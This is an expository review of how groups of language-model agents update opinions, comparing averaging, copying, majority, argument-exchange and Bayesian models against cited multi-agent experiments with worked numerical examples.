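Suppose an agent holds a value at 0 and gives a weight of 0.3 to a source at 1. Averaging always moves the agent to 0.3. If the agent instead copies the source with probability 0.3, it jumps to 1 in 30% of cases and stays at 0 in the rest. The mean is 0.3 under both rules, but the variance is 0 under averaging and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under copying.

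The same holds for whole groups. If agent i copies agent j with probability wᵢⱼ, its expected next score is wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ, which is the DeGroot average. So the scores of copying agents, averaged over many runs, follow the DeGroot model in every round. The three agents that started at 74, 100 and 0 all end at 64 if they average. If they copy, they all end at 74, all at 100 or all at 0, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which are the centralities of the agents that started with those scores. The mean of those outcomes is also 64.

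An agent that averages always moves the same fraction of the way to a given source, while one that copies moves all the way or not at all. An experimenter can't tell the two rules apart from the mean of many runs, so a test has to look at individual agents.

Language models sample their answers, so a single answer can look like copying even when the agent's probability moved by averaging. For example, averaging might leave an agent with a 30% probability of answering 1. Asking the same question twice should separate the two cases. An agent that has adopted a view repeats its answer, while one with a 30% probability of answering 1 gives two different answers 42% of the time.

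Models seem to commit to an answer once they state it. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small committees of models debate survey questions on political and social issues. After reading only the question, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 46% to the option it went on to choose. After it stated that choice, the probability was 93%. For another model, Inkling, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. Qian attributes these increases to stating an answer, not to the debate. A small shift in probability can therefore become a full change of position when the agent answers.

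### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how agents choose between two meaningless names, "k" and "z". At each step, one agent read a list of all the other agents' choices and made its own. Let m be the share of agents choosing the first name minus the share choosing the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first name closely followed the curve

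P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The agent chooses at random when β, the majority force, is 0, and follows even a small majority more reliably as β increases.

If each updating agent copied a random agent, P(m) would be the straight line ½(m + 1), and the majority's lead would stay the same on average. Under the S-shaped curve, an updating agent's average choice is 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm), counting the first name as 1 and the second as −1. This is about βm when the lead is small, so a small lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. It stops growing when m = tanh(βm), which for β = 1.5 means about 93% of agents choose the same name.

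Full agreement requires a stronger force. Even when everyone else agrees on a name, an agent picks the other one with probability about e^(−2β), so about N·e^(−2β) of N agents dissent each round. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the point where β drops to ½ ln N, beyond which agreement takes impractically long. The critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was well above ½ ln N even at 1,000 agents.

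Itkin used the same prompt with six models, some of them newer, and traced the fall in β to how well agents identify the majority. Agents followed a three-to-one majority in lists of any length, but some models missed slim majorities more often as the list grew. When Itkin added the totals for each name to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed slim majorities in lists of every length without the totals.

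However, GPT-4o's performance also held up in long lists when Itkin asked only which name was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences in simple counting tasks. The model can apparently find the majority when asked to, but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its own choice.

Itkin counts a group as reaching consensus whenever β is above 1, which partly explains the large gap between the two sets of critical sizes (about 900 for GPT-4o, instead of 80). DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9 at every size, so it has no critical size by Itkin's standard. By the stricter standard, its groups quickly reach full agreement only if they have up to about 45 agents. Larger groups would settle with about 97% of agents on one name.

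These experiments rule out random copying for most of the models, but they can't rule out averaging. The agents had no memory and didn't see their own previous choice, so they had no earlier position to keep or move away from. An agent could also average the list, get 0.6, and then choose the majority's name because it had to pick one.

### Switching on questions of fact

Agents that can see their own previous answer also respond to majorities. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents answer multiple-choice questions, then answer again under different conditions. On questions where the agents had disagreed, 37% of answers changed when an agent reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer. Any study of adoption needs this control, because some of those changes would match another agent's answer by chance. Among answers that stayed the same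 after reconsideration, 29% changed to another agent's answer once the agent could see the others' choices.

In a further test, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the correct answer. With none, one, two and three correct peers, the agent was right 5.6%, 14.0%, 61.2% and 89.2% of the time. If the agent copied a random peer, each additional correct peer would raise its accuracy by the same amount. The actual increases were 8, 47 and 28 points, and the largest came when the second correct peer split the group evenly between the correct answer and the wrong one. These figures roughly fit the S-shaped curve with β near 2, although the agents may also have recognised some answers as correct.

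*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports that when groups of three agents started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, they ended on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. With equal weights, random copying predicts 67% and the majority rule predicts 100%, so the results are closer to copying. Even the excess over 67% may not come from social influence, because all three agents ran on the same model and the answer that two of them gave was more likely to be the model's default.

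### Conventions and committed minorities

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) randomly paired agents within groups of 24 and had each pick one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents earned 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions but not the fact that it belonged to a group. With all four models tested, groups came to share a single letter, and with three of the models they did so within 15 rounds.

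In a version with two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents almost always adopted their partner's letter after one interaction. They kept their own letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. They copied less consistently as their memories grew. Agents that had mismatched twice, most recently by playing Q against M, switched to M 85% of the time. Agents with the same history but the letters reversed switched to Q only 45% of the time. Although agents had shown no clear preference on their first move, their groups settled on M more often than on Q.

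The researchers then took groups that had settled on one letter and introduced committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the language model and on which letter the group had settled on. Below the critical share, the group stayed mixed.

This is strong evidence against both averaging and simple copying, at least for the models that switched only when the minority was large. Under either rule, a minority that never changes will eventually convert everyone else, however small it is. If each agent copied its latest partner and a quarter of the group always used the new letter, fewer than one in a thousand of the others would still use the old letter after 30 interactions. A threshold rule fits better, probably because one mismatch has little effect on an agent that also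 remembers four matches.

These choices are actions, not just stated opinions, but they reveal little about values. The agents earned points for matching, and one letter was as good as another. An agent that switches to M to avoid losing points hasn't come to value M, just as drivers who switch sides of the road at a border haven't changed their values.

### How far the answer format creates the jumps

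An agent that averages its own opinion with its neighbours' can appear to adopt another view whole if it has to round its answer. Suppose an agent at 0 keeps a weight s on its own opinion, splits the rest equally among its neighbours, and must answer 0 or 1. If a share p of the neighbours are at 1, its average is (1 − s)p. It answers 1 when this average exceeds ½, or equivalently when p exceeds 1/(2(1 − s)). With s = 0 this is the majority rule. With s = 0.3 it is a threshold rule that requires more than about 71% of the neighbours to be at 1, and with s = 0.5 or more the agent never switches. A threshold observed on a two-option question may therefore come from an agent that averages and gives some weight to its own opinion.

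In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) compared letting agents answer freely with having them choose among three prepared statements. Groups of 18 agents, running on Llama 3 or Mistral, discussed whether an item should receive full, partial or no funding. In each of 90 rounds, two randomly chosen agents read each other's opinions and updated their own.

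Agents that answered freely often proposed a midpoint between the two amounts, as averaging predicts. But many that had given no funding refused to move, and Mistral agents often named no amount at all. Final opinions were fairly diverse. For example, when Llama 3 groups started evenly split between full and no funding for a neutral item, on average 3% of agents ended up favouring full funding, 82% partial funding and 16% none. When the item was "destructive bombs", 62% ended up favouring none.

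The multiple-choice format mostly produced consensus. With Llama 3, 83% of the 63 set-ups that began with some disagreement ended with every agent choosing partial funding in all 20 runs. With Mistral, 97% did. When agents could also see their own two previous opinions, these figures fell to 67% and 73%.

The starting positions rule out adoption as the explanation for this consensus. In nine of the 63 set-ups, no agent initially favoured partial funding. Mistral failed to reach unanimous partial funding in only two of the 63, so in at least seven of those nine, every agent ended on an option that nobody had held at the start. Agents that only copy one another can't do this, whether they follow one neighbour, a majority or a threshold.

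Rounding the group's average doesn't explain the results either. In another nine set-ups, 16 of the 18 agents began in favour of full funding. If partial funding counts as 50%, the average was 92%, which is closest to full funding, yet at least seven of these set-ups also ended in unanimous partial funding. Partial funding may be the model's default choice. Rounding within pairs could also produce this outcome. When an agent at 100% meets one at 50%, the midpoint of 75% is equally close to both options. If agents choose partial funding in such ties, it would spread one pair at a time.

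Some experiments fix the size of every change in advance. In Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, an agent on a scale from 0 to 6 moves one step toward its partner if it accepts the partner's argument and one step away if it rejects the argument. An agent at 0 that finds a partner at 6 completely convincing still moves only to 1. Such experiments can measure how often agents change and in which direction, but not how far they would have moved without a fixed step size. *The incremental voter model* (2026) describes a similar process mathematically. Its agents hold opinions on a scale of whole numbers and tend to move toward another agent's opinion instead of copying it.

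A finer scale without fixed steps gives better evidence. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues report both how often agents changed their view of remote work and the average size of the change, counting no change as zero. Dividing the second number by the first gives the average size of the changes that did occur:

| Model | Very open agents | Very stubborn agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.25 | 0.21 |
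| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The available views were 0.2 apart, so a typical change was one or two steps. Since 60% of the tested pairs were at least 0.6 apart, copying would usually have required a larger jump, although agents changed less often when the distance was very large. These averages could include a few complete jumps among many small moves, but they suggest that agents mostly use intermediate positions when a scale has them. Many of the jumps in experiments with two or three options therefore probably come from the format.

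### Gradual change beneath a fixed choice

Even when an agent can only keep or switch its answer, the probabilities behind the answer can move by any amount. Batra and colleagues measured the odds that an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own previous one. For Qwen3.5-9B, showing the agent the answers of peers who disagreed, without their reasoning, multiplied these odds by about 1.8 on average. If the odds were 1 to 4 before, they become 1.8 to 4, and the agent's most likely answer stays the same. If they were 3 to 4, they become 5.4 to 4, and the peer's answer becomes the most likely. Someone who sees only the most likely answer would therefore mistake the same partial shift for no change in the first case and complete adoption in the second.

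In Qian's debates, agents switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns. In one group of cases, nearly all the switches came with an explicit concession. When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer who had just objected to its view, it switched in all 35 cases in committees of OpenAI models and in 11 of 20 cases in committees of models from different companies. When it kept disagreeing, it switched at most 3% of the time.

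An agent could keep its chosen option and still agree less with its earlier statement. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier statement, including its reasons, fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but the probability of its chosen option hardly changed. Inkling's rating rarely changed. An experimenter who recorded only Qwen's chosen option would conclude that it had ignored the objection, but might conclude from the rating alone that it was moving steadily toward its peer.

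The same problem arises with conduct, since an agent either shares a user's data or doesn't, even if its willingness to share changes gradually. Measuring the smallest time saving for which it shares the data would reveal the gradual change. Suppose this threshold is 10 minutes for one agent and 30 for another. If the first agent's threshold rises to 20 after they talk, the agent has moved part of the way. If the threshold rises to 30, the agent has adopted the other's standard whole. A test that offered only a 15-minute saving would record the same switch from sharing to refusing in both cases.

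## Do agents respond to arguments or to positions?

Averaging and adoption both represent a message as a position that an agent can move toward. But agents that talk in prose also give reasons, and a new reason can affect an agent that already agrees with the conclusion.

Psychologists developed persuasive-arguments theory to explain group polarization, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. According to the theory, people base their opinions on the reasons they know. When a group leans one way, most of the reasons its members know favour that side, so most of the reasons they share do too. Members who hear new reasons for their side then hold their view more strongly.

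### Computing a position from reasons

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, turned this theory into a model. Each reason counts as +1 if it is for a proposal (pro) and −1 if it is against (con). An agent's position is the average over the reasons it holds:

position = (pro reasons − con reasons) / (pro reasons + con reasons)

When two agents meet, one passes on a reason picked at random from those it holds, and the other adopts it. In the main version of the model, an agent that learns a new reason forgets the one it has gone longest without hearing. In a second version, agents forget nothing.

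Suppose two agents that forget nothing are discussing whether to delete users' data after a week. Each holds two pro reasons and one con reason, so each has a position of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. They have the same con reason but different pro reasons. After they share all their reasons, each holds four pro reasons and one con reason, and both positions are (4 − 1)/5 = 0.60. Every weighted average of 0.33 and 0.33 is 0.33, so averaging can't produce this result.

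How far the agents move depends on which reasons they had in common:

| Reasons in common at the start | Reasons after sharing | New position |
|---|---|---|
| The con reason | 4 pro, 1 con | 0.60 |
| The con reason and one pro reason | 3 pro, 1 con | 0.50 |
| None | 4 pro, 2 con | 0.33 |
| All three | 2 pro, 1 con | 0.33 |
| Both pro reasons | 2 pro, 2 con | 0 |

Both agents start at 0.33 in every row, so a model that records only positions can't predict which of these outcomes will occur.

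The row with no common reasons is a special case of a general result. If agents with positions x₁ and x₂ hold n₁ and n₂ reasons and have none in common, full sharing takes both to (n₁x₁ + n₂x₂)/(n₁ + n₂). This is a weighted average that gives more weight to the agent with more reasons. If they have k reasons in common, with an average value of c, the result is

(n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ − kc) / (n₁ + n₂ − k)

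In the first row this is (1 + 1 + 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.60. So after full sharing, argument exchange differs from averaging only because agents count a common reason once.

Mäs and Flache tested the theory by asking 96 people to choose a site for a leisure centre somewhere between two towns. Each person received two reasons for one town and one for the other, and everyone who leaned toward the same town received the same opposing reason. In the first three exchanges, people met only others who leaned their way, so any new reason they heard supported their own side. The two camps moved further apart when people exchanged reasons, whether or not they also saw each other's positions. When they exchanged only positions, the distance hardly changed.

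### Do groups of AI agents become more extreme?

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, looked for group polarization in groups of four AI agents. The agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed a question until they agreed, and then rated it again. Across 24 set-ups with three language models, the group's mean fell by 0.09 on average, and in 21 set-ups the final mean was between 1 and 2. The final mean was 0.19 higher when agents were told that they find it easier to agree with arguments they haven't heard before, but this difference was too small to establish an effect. Telling agents to say what they think instead of settling in the middle made the discussions two and a half times as long, but the ratings still ended near the middle.

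These results look like averaging, but the design was unlikely to reveal any effect of exchanging arguments. All four agents in a group ran on the same model, and the set-up varied their ratings, not the reasons they knew, so each agent could probably have thought of most of what the others told it. One agent also started at 3, the top of the scale, so no agent could finish above the group's highest starting rating. Even a rise in the mean could have come from averaging with extra weight on that agent. A better test would start all four agents at 1 and give each different reasons for that rating.

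In other experiments, agents became more extreme. Bu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *GraphWake* that groups polarize more when agents remember and restate arguments for their own side. Some of the agents studied by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues became more extreme after reading a more moderate post from their own side. A new reason in the post could have caused this, but the agents' prompt had listed this reaction as a possibility.

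### The same position with different text

A more direct test keeps the position fixed and changes the text that comes with it. Hao and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, where a single peer favoured a wrong answer. The table shows how often agents adopted that answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
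| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible argument for it | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A specific argument raised each model's rate of adopting the answer by 17 to 31 points compared with the answer alone, so the agents weren't responding only to positions. The arguments were longer than the other messages, but length can't fully explain the effect, because the generic text was also much longer than a bare claim and made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer. GPT-4o distinguished less between generic text and a real argument, since generic text raised its rate by 13 points over a bare claim and a real argument added only 9 more. (The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so its rates would be lower in an ordinary debate.) Every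 argument was wrong, so these agents responded to how plausible an argument seemed rather than to whether it was sound.

Batra and colleagues took real messages from debates and separated the answer from the reasoning. Seeing only the reasoning, with the final answer line removed, multiplied Qwen3.5-9B's odds of adopting the peer's answer by 3.7. Seeing only the answer multiplied them by 1.8, and seeing the whole message multiplied them by about 7. On questions about values, the reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the sum of the two separate effects, measured in log-odds, in all three models tested. This probably overstates the influence of reasons, because reasoning usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line.

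The same experiments also count against a rule based purely on reasons, under which a reason has the same force whoever gives it. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's text as the agent's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, the odds that the agent chose the answer in that text rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Describing a peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one raised the odds by a factor of 1.8 to 6.7.

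An agent can also hold to a position without giving any reasons for it. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), about half the agents changed sides during a discussion if nothing reminded them of their starting position. Far fewer changed sides after restating that position in one line, and arguing for it at length had no greater effect. Much of the switching could also occur without any peers.

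The reasons an agent writes down are poor evidence of what changed its mind. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one when interrupted. When agents reconsidered alone, the figure was 13% to 35%.

Wording can matter even when the position and the reasons stay the same. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues showed agents that opposed remote work a post in favour of it. When they added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed, the average shift toward the post's author fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and the share of agents that moved toward the author fell from 53% to 27%. A model that counts reasons can't explain this any better than one that uses only positions, because the added sentence contained no reason.

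### Numbers and written arguments

Whether an agent responds more to an argument or to a number depends on the model. In Yang's experiments, replacing a neighbour's number with a written argument roughly doubled GPT-5.5's response to changes in that neighbour's view but weakened DeepSeek's. If the neighbour's view rises by 40 points, GPT-5.5 moves 7 points after reading a number and 14 after reading an argument, while DeepSeek moves 17 points after a number and 11 after an argument.

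Yang suggests that a persuasive paragraph gives an agent more evidence than a number does. That would explain the result for GPT-5.5 but not the one for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may find fault with the arguments, or prose may convey the neighbour's exact position less clearly. If an agent can't distinguish a paragraph written by a neighbour at 60 from one written by a neighbour at 80, it will respond less to the difference between them.

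Measuring only the response to changes in a neighbour's view can also miss some of an argument's effect. Suppose that any argument for a claim raises an agent's score by 10 points, whether the argument's author has a score of 60 or 90. The measured response to the author's position is then zero, even though every argument raised the agent's score. Starnini and colleagues call rules like this directional updating, in which a message pushes readers in its own direction whatever their current opinion. An experimenter can detect this effect by comparing agents that read an argument with agents that read nothing.

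### The reasons an agent already has

In Mäs and Flache's model, a new reason has less effect on an agent that already holds many. If an agent holds one pro reason and no con reasons, hearing one con reason lowers its opinion from 1 to 0. If it holds nine pro reasons and no con reasons, hearing one con reason lowers its opinion only to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Experiments with language models partly support this. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared persuaders of different ability. When the model being persuaded had no opinion, the best and worst persuaders differed by only 6.3 percentage points. When it had an opinion, success depended on the quality of the arguments, and stronger persuaders did better.

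However, counting reasons fails in other cases. *MillStone* (2025) describes a model that always opposed the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, when it read only arguments against the law. When the researchers included one argument in favour, the model opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. If every reason had equal force, one couldn't outweigh several. That argument may have been unusually strong, or the model may tend to give balanced answers whenever it sees both sides.

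One-sided arguments often fail to change a model's opinion too. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026), most opinions that were negative or neutral at first stayed that way after the model read only arguments in favour. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) found that the effect can depend on whether the argument supports or opposes a statement. On a scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek-R1's average agreement with 62 political statements was 0.39 with no argument, 0.35 with a supporting argument and −0.53 with an opposing one.

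### Debates over the Ship of Theseus

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (published in 2025 as *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*), Cau, Pansanella and colleagues studied which arguments agents accept. Populations of 140 agents debated the ancient puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has gradually replaced every part. In each exchange, one agent argued for its position. The other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and could change its own position by at most one step on a seven-point scale. Some populations discussed the claim that the ship remains the same, and others discussed the claim that it becomes completely different.

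Populations running on Mistral came to agree with whichever claim they discussed, whether it was that the ship stays the same or that it becomes different. These claims contradict each other, so the agents' reasons about the ship can't have decided the outcome. Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from speakers who agreed with the claim more than they did, but as few as 20% from speakers who agreed less. Populations running on Llama 3 were more consistent, mostly agreeing with the first claim and mildly disagreeing with the second. They may have followed the better arguments or had a default view of the puzzle. The acceptance rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because speakers with different positions also gave different arguments.

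An automated classifier labelled about a fifth of the arguments as fallacious, often because their premises were irrelevant to the conclusion. Listeners changed their opinion after 54% to 79% of the fallacious arguments, though they sometimes moved away from the speaker's opinion. Fallacious arguments therefore still had an effect, but only a comparison with sound arguments could show whether they persuade more or less often.

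### Can the weights absorb the effect of arguments?

A defender of averaging can reply that a good argument gives its source more weight. This explanation fits many of the results above. The agents that opposed remote work were on average 1 point away from the post's author, so their shifts correspond to a weight of 0.23 for the polite post and 0.06 for the dismissive one. A strong track record can raise a weight in the same way. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that a model based on Friedkin-Johnsen describes discussions among AI agents better than discussions among people, although the model has no term for the content of an argument.

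The reply has predictive value only if something other than the agent's response determines the weight. For example, separate agents could rate each message for persuasiveness before the experiment. Ratings by people might not work as well. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models with people who read the same replies to a post, and found that the models' reactions often differed from the people's, depending on the persuasion strategy and on how the argument was written.

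No weights can explain why two agents at 0.33 both move to 0.60. A model default of 0.90 could, by pulling both agents up. But an experimenter can rule this out by testing a second pair, whose agents share both pro reasons but have different con reasons. Argument exchange predicts that this pair will fall from 0.33 to 0. A single default can't pull one pair up and the other down when both start at the same score.

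Repetition can also test whether an agent responds to arguments or positions. Suppose an agent at 0 gives a weight of 0.3 to a source at 1 that keeps repeating the same reason. With averaging, the agent moves to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. With argument exchange and no forgetting, it moves only the first time. Averaging could match this if the weight dropped to zero after the first message and rose again whenever the source gave a new reason, but the weight would then describe the reason, not the source.

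A model can also keep averaging but apply it to reasons, as the formula of Mäs and Flache does. The agents' starting scores and the matrix W would then not be enough to predict where a group ends up, because the outcome would also depend on which agent holds which reason. An experimenter can control the reasons in an agent's context, but not the ones the model learned in training. An invented question, like the one about the leisure centre, would reduce this problem because the agents would know few reasons besides the ones they were given.

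## Do agents update like Bayesians?

Counting reasons, as in Mäs and Flache's model, gives every reason the same force. Bayesian updating lets some evidence count for more. An agent starts with a probability that a claim is true (its prior) and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false)

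If a message is four times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule moves an agent from even odds to 4 to 1, or from a probability of 0.5 to 0.8. The rule sometimes gives the same result as a weighted average, but in other cases no average can match it, depending largely on whether the agent's number is an estimate of a quantity or the probability of a claim.

### Estimates and probabilities

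Suppose an agent estimates an unknown quantity at 0.2, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is 4. It then hears an independent estimate of 0.8 with a precision of 1. (Only the ratio of the precisions matters here.) Bayes' rule weights each estimate by its precision:

(4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8)/(4 + 1) = 0.32

This is a DeGroot update with weights of 4/5 and 1/5. But the agent is now more certain, because precisions add, giving it a total of 5. The next equally precise message therefore gets a weight of 1/6. If that message is also 0.8, the Bayesian agent moves to 0.40, while an agent with fixed weights moves to 0.416. After ten such messages, the Bayesian agent is at 0.63 and the other is at 0.74.

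Fixed weights also make the order of messages matter. An agent that starts at 0.5 and gives each message a weight of 1/5 ends at 0.484 if it hears 0.9 and then 0.1, but at 0.516 if it hears 0.1 first. A Bayesian agent that considers both messages equally precise ends at 0.5 in either order.

The difference is larger when the number is a probability. Suppose each of two independent sources would by itself justify moving from 0.5 to 0.8. Each has a likelihood ratio of 4, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. An average of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 can't exceed 0.8. But if the second source only repeated the first, 0.8 would be correct, so an agent needs to know where the reports came from to choose the right answer.

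### Counting the same evidence twice

Agents that average with fixed weights don't account for where a report came from, so they treat repeated information as new. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this persuasion bias in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. It gives well-connected people more influence than the accuracy of their information justifies.

*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) works through a case with four agents that start with equally accurate private estimates. Agent 1 listens to agent 4, agents 2 and 4 each listen to agents 1 and 3, and agent 3 listens to everyone. Each agent weights its own estimate and every estimate it hears equally.

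The first round is correct Bayesian updating, because every estimate is new. The second round is not, because agents count some estimates again. Agent 4's estimate is now the average of the starting estimates of agents 1, 3 and 4, so when agent 1 averages it in, agent 1 counts its own starting estimate again. Agent 1 ends the round with a weight of 5/12 on its own starting estimate, 1/6 on agent 3's and 5/12 on agent 4's. A Bayesian agent that knew the network would subtract what it had already heard and give each starting estimate a weight of 1/3.

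If the averaging continues, the four starting estimates end up with weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, although each should count for 25%. When Brandts and colleagues ran this network with people for 16 rounds, the groups' estimates moved toward the average these weights give, and came close to it as people gained experience with the task. In a ring where everyone listened to two neighbours, the weights moved toward 25% each, as the model predicts, because repetition in a ring inflates everyone's influence equally.

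Evidence can also partly overlap. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave language models three reports from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. They varied how strongly the errors within a source were correlated and stated the correlation in the prompt. The last column below shows how probable a claim should be, starting from even odds, after three reports from one source agree on it.

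| Correlation within the source | Worth in independent reports | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 0.65 |

Averaging the three reports would give 0.65 in every row, which is right only for copies.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and it made their answers worse. Their mean squared distance from the exact Bayesian answer rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Applying the rule perfectly produces almost exactly that error, so both models must have been very close to the Bayesian answer without the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but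 better when they were copies. Without it, Haiku's typical error on copies was at least 17 points, probably because it counted the same report more than once.

These models had information about how the reports depended on one another, which agents in a conversation seldom have. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that it's impossible to tell from the reports alone how much evidence they share, so a group of agents would need a record of where each claim came from.

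### When doubt produces bounded confidence

A Bayesian agent may also give little weight to a view far from its own because it doubts the source. In *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models* (Martins, 2008), each agent thinks another agent might know nothing about the question. It assumes that an informed agent's estimate would probably be close to its own, while an uninformed agent's could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A very different estimate therefore suggests that the other agent is uninformed.

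Let p be the probability that the other agent is informed, before the listener hears its estimate. Let d be the distance between their estimates and σ the uncertainty of each, as a standard deviation. After hearing the estimate, the listener revises p to

p* = pφ/(pφ + 1 − p), where φ = e^(−d²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π))

It would move halfway to an agent it knew to be informed, so it moves by p*d/2. With p = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, the results are:

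| Distance | Revised probability that the source is informed | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |

(An exact calculation would replace σ² with 2σ², because both agents' errors contribute to the distance between them. Agents would then influence each other at greater distances, but the pattern would be the same.) Rounding p* to 0 or 1 turns the rule into bounded confidence, with σ determining the confidence bound.

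The bound stays fixed only if agents never become more certain. When Martins also let agents update their uncertainty, their average uncertainty fell from 0.1 to about 0.000016 in one simulation, so they ended up influencing only those who already almost agreed with them.

The agents of Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues showed a similar rise and fall in how often they changed their view of remote work, but their prompt had described such behaviour. An experimenter could test the explanation based on doubt by vouching for the source. If the listener begins almost certain that the source is informed (p = 0.999), the predicted shift at a distance of 0.4 rises from 0.0006 to 0.11. Under ordinary bounded confidence, vouching for the source would make no difference.

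### Bayesian rules that researchers built in

Some experiments with "Bayesian" agents can't show that language models are Bayesian, because the researchers wrote the update rule themselves. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) store two counts for each agent outside the language model, one of evidence for a claim and one of evidence against it. The agent's belief is the count in favour divided by the total. When an agent speaks, the model turns this belief into a comment. A second call to the model rates how strongly the comment supports the claim, as a number e between 0 and 1. Each listener then adds e to its count in favour and 1 − e to its count against.

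An agent with a belief of 0.2 and a total count of 4 moves to 0.32 when it hears a comment with e = 0.8, just as in the example with normal distributions. A second such comment would move it to 0.40 under exact Bayesian updating. It moves only to 0.38, because these agents lose 30% of the evidence they have gained from others before each new comment. However many times the agent hears 0.8, its belief never rises above about 0.47.

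If b is the current belief and b₀ the initial one, each step is

new belief = b + η(e − b) + ρ(b₀ − b)

Here η is the weight on the comment and ρ is the pull toward the initial belief. This is a Friedkin-Johnsen update, with weights that change at first and then settle. Without forgetting, ρ is zero, and Akbar and colleagues prove that the agents then reach consensus. The lasting disagreement in their simulations therefore comes from forgetting, which departs from Bayes' rule.

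The design also treats every comment as new evidence. Twenty agents discussed one question for 20 rounds and received no outside information, so most comments repeated earlier ones. A Bayesian agent that knew this would have stopped updating early.

The researchers measured how accurately agents convey their beliefs to one another in language. The speaker's belief and the listener's reading of it correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 in all four models, but when agents had almost no attachment to their initial beliefs, small errors in one direction built up over the rounds. Groups with an initial mean of 0.50 reached consensus at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. With Claude, for example, listeners read a speaker's belief of 0.35 as 0.24 on average. The question concerned transport in a fictional town, so the models had little reason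 to prefer either side. An experimenter who saw only the final scores could easily mistake this distortion for a model default.

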